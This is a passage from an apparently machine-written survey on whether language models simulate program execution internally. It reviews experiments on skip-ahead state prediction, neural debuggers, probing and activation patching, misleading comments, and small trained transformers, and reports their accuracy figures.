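In the same experiment, training on output prediction slightly lowered accuracy on input prediction, and vice versa. In Meta's ablation, training on traces raised accuracy by 29 points on output prediction but only 6 on input prediction. Gu and colleagues suggested that the two tasks draw on a shared ability, but if they shared most of what they require, better output prediction should have brought a larger gain on input prediction.

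### Jumping several lines ahead

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also trained a single-state model to skip ahead. It receives the current state and a number from 1 to 10, and must give the state after that many lines without writing the states in between.

When Listing 2 is about to append its first item, `i` is −4 and `nums` is still [2, 6, 1, 3, 1]. Four executed lines later, it has appended two items and is about to append a third. The loop alternates between two lines, so a model can predict without using the list that the program will be back at the `append` line, with `i` at −2. Predicting the list is harder because the first append adds a 6 and shifts the position that the second one reads. The correct list is [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3], but a model that reads both items from the original list will predict [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1]. To get the list right, a model has to account for the skipped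 state in some way.

This makes skipping a more direct test of internal simulation than output prediction. The model writes no intermediate states, so it can't use them to work out the answer. It also has to give the value of every variable at an arbitrary point in the run. Those values are much harder to guess from the program's purpose than a final True or False, and nobody is likely to have published them for the model to memorise. Finally, an experimenter can change the length of the jump while keeping the program and starting state the same.

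The next table compares single-line predictions with averages over jumps of one to ten lines, before and after training. The two trained columns come from separate models.

| Correct part of the state | Untrained, next line | Untrained, 1–10 lines | Trained, next line | Trained, 1–10 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line to execute next | 53.8% | 16.8% | 99.5% | 95.1% |
| Loop iterators | 39.6% | 12.3% | 99.7% | 96.4% |
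| Variables | 26.9% | 16.0% | 97.7% | 66.8% |
| Whole state | 10.6% | 1.8% | 96.3% | 79.0% |

Accuracy falls gradually as the jump gets longer, and the model becomes less confident. Control flow and iterators remain fairly easy to predict several lines ahead, while variables and return values become harder. This would be expected if the model can often infer its place in the loop from a pattern but has to compute the values.

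We can use the variable score to estimate how reliably the model handles the lines it skips. If it handled each skipped line as accurately as the single-line model handles a written one (97.7%), and its errors were independent, it would get the variables right in about 88% of jumps on average. It actually gets them right in 66.8%, which corresponds to about 92.5% accuracy per line, or roughly three times as many errors. This estimate is rough, and the scores are slightly puzzling because whole states are right more often than variables. That is possible only if more than a third of the target states had no variables to predict, perhaps because the jump ended at the return.

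When the model chose its own jumps by taking the prediction it was most confident in, it got 60.8% of CRUXEval outputs right with an average of 2.9 predictions. The version that writes every line got 73.3% right with 8.3 predictions, and the version that answers at once got 49.3%. Overall, accuracy rose with the number of states the model wrote. On programs with nested loops, however, skipping did worse than answering at once (43% against 47%), so the jumps the model is confident in can still be wrong.

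A search for the shortest chain of jumps that leads to the right output finds one for 70.3% of the functions, and these chains take only 1.8 predictions on average. The search uses the correct answer to choose among many chains, so 70.3% is an upper limit on what the model could achieve by choosing better.

A correct jump doesn't prove that the model computes the states one by one. The model may merge two appends into one operation, or the skipped lines may not depend on each other. Ten lines are also far fewer than the model's 32 layers, so these jumps don't test what happens when there are more steps than layers. A stricter test would compare jumps over lines that each depend on the previous result with equally long jumps over independent lines. If accuracy fell only for the dependent lines, the serial computation would be the source of the difficulty.

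### A model trained as a debugger

Programmers use a debugger to pause a program at a chosen line or run it to the end of a function. Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, trained language models to predict the state after such commands. They fine-tuned Code World Model on 50 billion tokens of debugger data and trained smaller models, with 1.8 billion parameters, from scratch. These are their scores on CRUXEval outputs when they predict the result in one jump:

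| Model | Jump to the return | Jump to a breakpoint at the return line |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8B, 50 billion tokens | 34.4% | 44.9% |
| 1.8B, 150 billion tokens | 48.0% | 57.7% |
| 32B, fine-tuned from Code World Model | 77.9% | 83.2% |

Code World Model scored 58.1% on a similar jump before this training, so the gain is about 20 points, or 11 points over its direct answers to an ordinary prompt. The first column is the safer measure of silent computation. A breakpoint prompt identifies the line that returns the result, and the program stops before running that line, so the prediction may leave out whatever the line computes.

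As in the skipping experiment, the models usually predicted the right line, and most errors were in variable values. Beck and colleagues also gave the models some of the intermediate states and asked them to jump the rest of the way. Accuracy fell as the share of skipped states grew, and it fell faster for the small models. With equal amounts of debugger data, the large model was about 5 points better at single steps but more than 15 points better at jumps.

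A larger model usually has more layers, which might explain its advantage on jumps. But the number of layers can't have been the only limit for the 1.8B model, since it gained 14 points from more training with the same number of layers.

### Models without this training

Before training, Llama 3.1 8B predicted the whole program state correctly only one time in ten, even when predicting just one line ahead. The unfamiliar format was probably part of the problem. Training on traces teaches a model how to write a state as well as how to compute one, so a large gain doesn't show that the model couldn't compute states before.

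The debugger results are better evidence that training added something new. In Beck and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on single steps levelled off early, but accuracy on jumps kept improving. A model that only had to learn the format would probably improve quickly on both. Code World Model had already trained on a very similar format, yet it still gained a lot from practice at jumps. Before that practice, it was evidently not simulating silently as well as a network of its size can, and comparable models trained on fewer traces are unlikely to do better.

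We can't tell from this how Code World Model got the other 58% to 67% of outputs right. It may have simulated the easier runs and failed on the rest, or it may have relied on shortcuts. The debugger model could also have learned better shortcuts instead of better simulation, since its training rewards the right state after a jump, however the model finds it.

Much larger models may acquire the ability in other ways. Apparently without reasoning first, GPT-5.2 scored 76% to 80% when Spiess and colleagues altered CRUXEval's inputs, names or code. This is close to the 32B debugger's 77.9%. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether GPT-5.2 trained on execution traces, so we can't tell whether a model can reach this level from ordinary code and text alone.

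## What happens inside the model while it predicts an output

When a model answers directly, it writes no intermediate steps that researchers can compare with the interpreter's. But if they have the model's weights, they can record its hidden states, look there for the values of the program's variables, and change those states to see whether the answer changes.

### Reading a value and replacing it

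Chen, Guo and colleagues used the following program, slightly condensed here, in *From Brewing into Resolution*:

```
def step(n, a, b):
    for i in range(n):
        a, b = b, a + 1
    return a
```

Each iteration moves `b` into `a`, and puts the old value of `a` plus 1 into `b`. The call `step(4, 3, 4)` goes through these states:

| Iterations completed | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
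| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |

The function returns 5. A shortcut also gives the exact answer. Every two iterations raise both variables by 1, so after four iterations `a` is its starting value plus 2.

To find out whether a model's hidden states contain the value of `a` after two iterations, researchers can train a probe:

1. Run the model on many programs of this kind and save the hidden state of one token at one layer.
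2. Label each saved hidden state with the true value of `a` after two iterations, which the interpreter supplies.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the label from the hidden state. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers for each possible value and picks the value with the largest sum.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on new programs.

A probe's high accuracy shows that the value can be computed from the hidden state, but the model may not have computed it. If the hidden state contains only the starting values, the probe itself can learn to add 1 to the first one. Even if the model did compute the value, its later layers may ignore it.

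Activation patching tests whether the answer depends on a hidden state. A researcher runs the model on two similar programs, such as `step(4, 3, 4)` and `step(4, 6, 4)`, which return 5 and 8. She then runs the first program again, but at one token and one layer she overwrites the hidden state with the one from the second program. The remaining layers continue from there. If *m* measures how strongly the model prefers 8 to 5, the effect of the patch is

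(*m*(patched) − *m*(first)) / (*m*(second) − *m*(first)).

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means the model now prefers 8 as strongly as it did on the second program. A high score shows that the answer depends on this hidden state. It doesn't show what the hidden state represents, which could be the starting value 6 in an early layer or the finished answer 8 in a late one.

Evidence for internal simulation has to combine the two methods. Probes should find the pairs (4, 4), (4, 5) and (5, 5) in that order, at successively higher layers or later tokens. When a researcher replaces one of these values, the model should give the output that the rest of the program would produce from the new value. If she changes `a` from 4 to 7 after two iterations, the remaining two iterations give (5, 8) and (8, 6), so the model should answer 8. If she changes `b` from 5 to 7 instead, they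 give (7, 5) and (5, 8), so the answer should stay 5. A model that repeats any inserted number would answer 7 both times, and one that used the shortcut would have no such intermediate values to replace.

### When the answer becomes readable and when it becomes usable

Chen and colleagues generated 24,300 short Python programs in six equal groups. Depending on its group, a program passes a value along unchanged, does arithmetic, chooses a branch, calls nested functions, repeats an update in a loop, or makes the same updates line by line without a loop. Every answer is a single digit, and the prompt ends with a comment such as `# The value of result is "`, so the model should give the digit as its next token. The researchers tested 16 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and used the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Coder 7B for the detailed analysis.

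They trained a linear probe at every layer to read the answer from the hidden state of the prompt's last token. To test whether the model itself could use that hidden state, they inserted it into a new prompt that contained the final comment but not the program, and let the remaining layers produce an answer. They subtracted the preference for certain digits, especially 1, that the model showed when given only the comment.

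In Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the probe first gave the right answer an average of 10.7 layers before both tests succeeded at the same layer. This gap is about 38% of the model's depth, and it ranged from 24% to 42% in the other models. The gap can't be negative, because the later point also requires the probe to be right. But when the researchers compared the tests separately, the probe was right no later than the other test in 74% of runs.

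Chen and colleagues interpret the gap as a period in which the model converts an answer it already has into a form it can use. Another explanation is that the probe guesses the answer before the model has computed it. Averaged over the models, the probe was first right on loops after only 12% of the layers, compared with 17% on programs that choose a branch. It seems unlikely that a model usually completes two to four iterations in its first few layers. A probe that can read the starting value and the number of iterations could often pick the right digit even if the model hadn't run the loop.

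Recording the *first* correct layer also counts lucky guesses, and the probe has a new chance to make one at each layer. The average gap stayed at about ten layers when the researchers required two or three correct layers in a row. But hidden states at neighbouring layers are similar, so the probe may well repeat a lucky guess from one layer to the next.

Some evidence suggests that the early hidden states contain useful information. In runs where the probe found the answer but the two tests never succeeded together, the researchers took the hidden state from the first layer where the probe was right and mixed it into a layer near the end. This corrected 22% to 38% of the wrong answers they tried it on. Runs that had already succeeded mostly stayed correct, but this control doesn't show how often a hidden state from an unrelated program would have produced the right digit by chance.

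A probe for the final answer gives little evidence about intermediate states. For `step(4, 3, 4)`, it would find a 5 in the model's hidden states before the model answers, whether the model simulates each iteration, adds 2 to the starting value, or guesses 5.

### Nested calls

The results for nested functions are better evidence of how far the model can follow a run. In one example, the innermost function turns 2 into 1, and the two functions around it each add 1, giving 3. The share of runs that passed both tests at some layer and ended with the right answer fell from 61.1% with one nested function to 2.5% with three.

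Three nested calls require only a few steps, so a model with 28 layers that completed one step per layer should not have run out of layers. Either each step takes several layers, or the model doesn't have a general method for following calls without writing out the steps.

About 40% of the runs with three nested calls still passed both tests at some layer, but nearly all of these ended with a wrong answer. Later layers may have overwritten a correct result. Many of these runs may also have passed by luck, since each had 28 chances. Across all runs with three nested calls, the model's accuracy was only about 5%, below the 10% expected from random digits. The model must therefore have favoured particular wrong answers, such as the result of an inner call, or answered with something other than a digit.

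The same model scored 50.5% on 200 CRUXEval items when it answered directly. The prompts differ, because the CRUXEval prompt includes worked examples. Still, a model that gets half of CRUXEval right but nearly always fails on three nested calls probably doesn't get its CRUXEval answers by following long sequences of states.

The model also seems to get some of the generated programs right by using simpler cues. Among runs that never passed both tests, the model was right more often when the answer appeared as a digit in the code. The difference was clearest for programs that pass a value along or choose a branch, where copying a digit from the code can give the right answer.

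### The same updates with and without a loop

The most direct test of whether the model works like an interpreter compares loops with the same updates written out. For `step`, the written-out version contains the line `a, b = b, a + 1` four times. Both versions have the same starting values and answer. An interpreter that handled each line the same way would go through the pairs (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 5) and (5, 6) in both.

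Qwen2.5-Coder 7B got about 42% of the loops right and about 34% of the unrolled versions. This difference is much smaller than the drops of around 70 points that Orvalho and Kwiatkowska reported after unrolling loops. The probe first found the answer at similar layers in both versions, but in the unrolled version the answer less often reached the point where the model's own layers could use it.

Chen and colleagues examined 107 matched pairs with two interacting variables, as in `step`. The model's preference for the right answer was similar in both versions up to layer 21, then became stronger for the loop. Each transformer layer contains attention, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that transforms each token's hidden state separately. The researchers traced the difference mainly to the MLPs in the last few layers.

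To test this, they took pairs in which the model got the written-out version wrong. They ran that version again, but replaced the MLP outputs at layers 25 and 26 with those from the matching loop:

| What they transferred | Share of the preference gap closed | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs at layers 25 and 26, matching loop | 82.6% | 13 of 70 |
| MLP output at layer 26, matching loop | 59.8% | 1 of 70 |
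| Attention output at layer 26, matching loop | 10.9% | none |
| MLP output at layer 26, unrelated program | 29.5% | none |

The late MLPs evidently help cause the difference. However, the unrelated program provides a control only for the transfer at layer 26, which corrected just one answer. Without a similar control for both layers, we can't tell how many of the 13 corrections depended on the matching loop.

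The transfer also doesn't show how the model found the answer. Both programs return the same digit, so the MLP outputs from the loop may only strengthen an answer the model had already found. Chen and colleagues limit their explanation to this model and this kind of program. In a related analysis of how wrong digits overtake right ones, they found that attention mattered more in some model families and MLPs in others.

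The unequal results are evidence against a uniform step-by-step interpreter inside the model. They don't rule out simulation, because a model could read one version less reliably and then simulate what it had read. In the written-out version, for example, it has to keep track of its place among four identical lines. The shortcut would also explain the advantage for loops, because the call `step(4, 3, 4)` includes the number of iterations, while a model reading the written-out version has to count the lines before it can use the formula.

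### Names and comments that contradict the code

The experiments on misleading comments did not show whether a false comment replaced the model's computation or overrode its result. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) used patching to find where conflicts between code and its names or comments affect the answer. They wrote 45 sets of three short Python programs. In the first version of each set, the names and comments agree with the code. In the second, a small change to a name or comment, such as "odd" in place of "even", makes it contradict the code. In the third, the names and comments stay the same but the code changes, for example from a 0 to a 1 in the condition.

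The percentages of right outputs for four open models were:

| Model | Words and code agree | Words changed | Code changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9 | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | 64.4 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8 | 35.6 | 33.3 |

Accuracy fell by 39.7 percentage points on average. Up to 49% of a model's answers to the contradictory programs matched what the misleading words implied.

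These figures probably overstate how often words mislead models on ordinary code, because the researchers kept only programs whose contradiction affected at least one of the four models. In programs that return True or False, a wrong answer will also usually match the misleading words, whatever caused the mistake. But the models got most of the original programs right, and changing the code in one or two places shouldn't make it much harder to simulate. Many of the original answers must therefore have depended at least partly on the words.

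Abdelsalam and colleagues then swapped hidden states between the consistent and contradictory versions, one token and one layer at a time. The patches that moved the answer most were at three kinds of places:

| Where they replaced the hidden state | Typical layer with the largest effect | Median effect |
|---|---|---|
| The changed word or code | 2 | 1.01 |
| A few tokens in between | 10–11 | 0.52 |
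| The last token of the prompt | 23–26 | 1.00 |

The effects of about 1 in the first and last rows are almost inevitable. Replacing the changed word's hidden state in an early layer nearly turns one prompt into the other, and replacing the last token's hidden state in a late layer inserts a nearly finished answer. The tokens in between are more interesting. In one example, changing "even" to "odd" affected the hidden state of the `0` in the condition that tests for evenness, which in turn affected the answer.

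This suggests that a misleading word can influence how the model processes the code, instead of only overruling a result at the end. The evidence is limited because half of the patching runs had at most one such token. These hidden states may also pass on information about the word without combining it with the condition. The researchers didn't look for the programs' intermediate values, so their results can't show whether the models simulated the programs when nothing misled them.

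### What a variable does over a run

A model may represent what a variable is for without representing its successive values. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) studied eleven roles that a variable can have in a program, such as a "gatherer", which accumulates values, and a "most-wanted holder", which keeps the best value found so far. In `abc310_e`, the contest program that counts stretches of a string, `ans` is a gatherer.

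The researchers used fixed rules to label variables by role in 126,926 source files, and trained linear probes on five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The probes ranked a variable with a given role above a similar variable without it about 91% of the time. Giving the variables neutral names lowered that figure by less than 2 percentage points, so the probes weren't relying mainly on names like `total` or `best`.

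To test whether the probes responded to the variable's behaviour, the researchers edited the code so that the variable lost its role. The probes scored the original higher than the edited version in 81% to 88% of pairs, compared with 75% for a classifier that saw only the characters of the code. The models' hidden states therefore contain modestly more information about roles than that classifier found in the text. At the threshold chosen for yes-or-no decisions, the probes still assigned the old role to 68% to 71% of the edited variables.

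Vasson and colleagues also tested whether they could use these representations to control the code a model writes. They added directions associated with a role to the hidden states of Google's Gemma models. This often changed the roles in the resulting programs, but it also often broke the programs. When they counted only changes in programs that passed their tests, these directions had no clear overall advantage over random ones.

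Even if a model uses variables' roles to predict outputs, this wouldn't imply that it simulates execution. A model that identifies a variable as holding the largest item so far can find the largest item in the list without stepping through the loop.

### A robot's position while a model writes its program

The best evidence about intermediate states comes from smaller models trained on artificial tasks. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a 350-million-parameter model on Karel, a teaching language whose programs move a robot around a grid. Each training example showed five grids before and after a program ran, followed by the program, which had 6 to 10 instructions and no loops or branches. The examples never showed the intermediate grids. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new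 sets of grids.

Jin and Rinard used probes on the model's hidden states as it wrote each program to read the robot's direction, its distance from where it started and whether it faced an obstacle. The probes did far better than at their worst point earlier in training, and they improved as the model got better at writing correct programs. But the hidden states might have contained only a list of the instructions so far, and the probes might have learned to work out the robot's position from that list.

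To test this, Jin and Rinard reassigned the meanings of the instructions. For example, `turnRight` might now move the robot forward. They worked out where the robot would be under the new meanings and trained new probes to read this from the same hidden states. If the hidden states contained only a list of instructions, the new probes should do about as well as the original ones. These are the average accuracies, as percentages:

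| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Small network, one hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Small network, two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

All three probes did better with the real meanings, so the hidden states apparently contain some information about the robot's actual state. But the most powerful probe reached 76% even for meanings that the model had never learned, so a large part of its 82% for the real meanings may come from the probe's own computation. This is a good reason to be cautious about probe results without such a control, particularly when the probe is more complex than a linear one.

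Jin and Rinard changed what the probes had to predict, but not the model's hidden states, so their experiment doesn't show that the model used the robot's position to choose the next instruction. They also averaged the hidden states over all layers, so we can't tell whether the robot's states appeared in order from one layer to the next. The task differs from predicting an output directly, because the model can update the robot's state a little with each token it writes.

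### Reshuffles merged in groups

Li and colleagues asked more directly which procedure a model uses. Their models receive up to 100 reshuffles of three or five objects in a row and predict the order after each one. Before looking inside the models, the researchers worked out what results probes and patches should give for different procedures.

If a model applies one reshuffle per layer, the probe should be able to read the correct order for one more position in the series at each layer. If it merges neighbouring reshuffles into groups, the number of readable positions should roughly double with each layer. Patching should show a similar difference in how quickly the final prediction stops depending on the hidden states of early tokens. Both methods gave evidence that the models merge reshuffles, and that some also calculate whether the total number of swaps is odd or even.

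In a model that merges, a readable intermediate state may play no part in the final answer. With eight reshuffles, the idealised procedure works like this:

| Layer | What the last token's hidden state covers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reshuffles 7–8 |
| 2 | Reshuffles 5–8 |
| 3 | Reshuffles 1–8 |

At the third layer, the model combines the effect of reshuffles 5–8 at the last token with the order after the fourth reshuffle, which it gets from an earlier token. The order after the sixth reshuffle can also be read from the model's activations, because the model has to predict it at the sixth reshuffle's position, but the final answer doesn't depend on it. A probe that found all eight orders would suggest step-by-step simulation, and only patching would show that the model doesn't use some of the earlier orders to compute the last one.

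The task made it unlikely that a model would work through the reshuffles one at a time. Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M, a small open language model with 12 layers, far too few to apply 100 reshuffles at one per layer. A model trained mostly on short runs might still learn to go step by step.

Models that differed only in the order of their training data sometimes learned different procedures. For some models, training them first to predict whether the number of swaps was odd or even made them learn the procedure that uses this calculation. Two models with the same design and nearly the same score may therefore have used different procedures. Models that only merged were generally more accurate on longer series, but their accuracy still fell quite suddenly beyond a certain length, usually close to the length used in training.

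### A number that moves from line to line

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, found something closer to one step at a time. They trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters on short programs whose lines assign either a digit or another variable. The last line asks for the value of one variable. Without the irrelevant lines, a program might look like this:

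```
b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

To answer, the model has to follow `z` back to `q`, then to `b`, and then to 8. The full programs have 16 assignments and require up to four such steps. The model got over 99.9% of new programs right.

The researchers made a second version of each program with a different starting digit, then copied hidden states from one version to the other. When a patch changed the answer to the new digit, they had found a place that carried the digit to the output. In many programs, the digit passed through the right-hand sides of successive assignments at about layers 6 to 9, then reached the variable in the question at about layer 10 and the last token in the final layers. On the longest chains of assignments, though, this signal faded after the second line, so the patches didn't capture everything the model did.

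Wu and colleagues also replaced only the small part of a hidden state that encodes a digit or a variable's name. The replacements had the expected effect in 92% of cases for digits and 87% for names. This nearly meets the criterion for internal simulation, because the researchers replaced a specific piece of information and predicted what would happen.

But the program only copies a digit, so every intermediate value is the same as the answer. In `step`, by contrast, the model has to turn (4, 5) into (5, 5) and then (5, 6). Wu and colleagues suggest that their model tracks only what it needs to find the requested value rather than the complete program state.

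Early in training, the same model relied on digits in the first two lines and got 56% of the programs right, because the answer was often there. The finished model still uses the first-line cue when the answer is on the first line, sending the digit almost directly to the end of the prompt. It follows the chain when the cue would fail. A model can therefore score above 99.9% on unseen programs without using the same method every time.

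### Intermediate results that are more than copies

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied a task in which each intermediate value is different. The model receives a series of numbers. Starting with the first, it must repeatedly multiply by the next number, add 1 and keep the remainder after division by 50. For 6, 9 and 4, the intermediate value is 5 (6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves a remainder of 5) and the answer is 21 (5 × 4 + 1).

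The model has only three layers, but it is a latent-reasoning model that produces six hidden "thought" vectors before it answers. During training, it learned to match the same network running in a mode that writes out its steps.

On problems with two calculations, the researchers could read the intermediate value from all six thought vectors. They then replaced hidden states in one problem with those from a second problem that had the same last number but a different intermediate value. The second problem uses 3, 5 and 4, and has an intermediate value of 16 and an answer of 15. If the model combines the inserted value with the last number as the task requires, moving the 16 into the first problem should change its answer from 21 to 15.

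Such replacements flipped the answer mainly at the marker before the thought vectors and at the first two vectors. The effect soon disappeared at later vectors, but a probe could still read the intermediate value there, so probing alone would have suggested that the model used the value throughout.

Liang and Pan found both intermediate values in the thought vectors when the task had three calculations. With four or more, they could usually read only the last one or two, so the model no longer seemed to go through every step. This may be partly because the task often discards earlier information. If the next number is 10, for example, only the previous value's remainder after division by 5 matters, so many different sequences of earlier steps lead to the same result. When they divided by a prime number instead, so that multiplying by a nonzero remainder never discarded information, accuracy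 dropped and the intermediate values became hard or impossible to read.

### How far the evidence reaches

No study here fully meets the criterion on ordinary programs, and the ones that come closest use the smallest models:

| Task | Size of the models | Intermediate values found | Effect of replacing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python programs with one-digit answers | 0.5 to 14 billion parameters | None, only the final answer | Not tested |
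| Python programs with contradictory words | 7 to 8 billion | None | Not tested |
| Writing programs for a robot | 350 million | Some information about position, direction and obstacles | Not tested |
| Reshuffling objects | Mostly 160 million | The order after each reshuffle | The answer depended on merged groups, not on each order in turn |
| Following assignments | 37.8 million | One digit, copied from line to line | The answer changed to the new digit |
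| Repeated multiplication and addition | Three layers, with six thought vectors | Up to two different values | The answer flipped on two-step problems |

Small transformers can therefore carry intermediate values in their activations and use them to reach an answer, at least over a few steps. But researchers trained each of these models on a single narrow task. A language model trained on varied text and code may have learned to do the same, or it may have learned cues and shortcuts that are enough for most of the programs it encounters.

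Chen and colleagues' two-variable programs would suit a stricter test on larger models. Researchers could train probes for `a` and `b` after every iteration, with reassigned instructions as a control, and then swap one variable's value between runs that the model gets right. Code World Model would be a good candidate because its weights are open and it was trained on program states. If it works through `step(4, 3, 4)` one iteration at a time, changing `a` after the first or third iteration should leave the answer at 5, because the remaining updates don't carry the changed value into the result. They do carry it after the second iteration, so changing `a` to 7 at that point should give 8.
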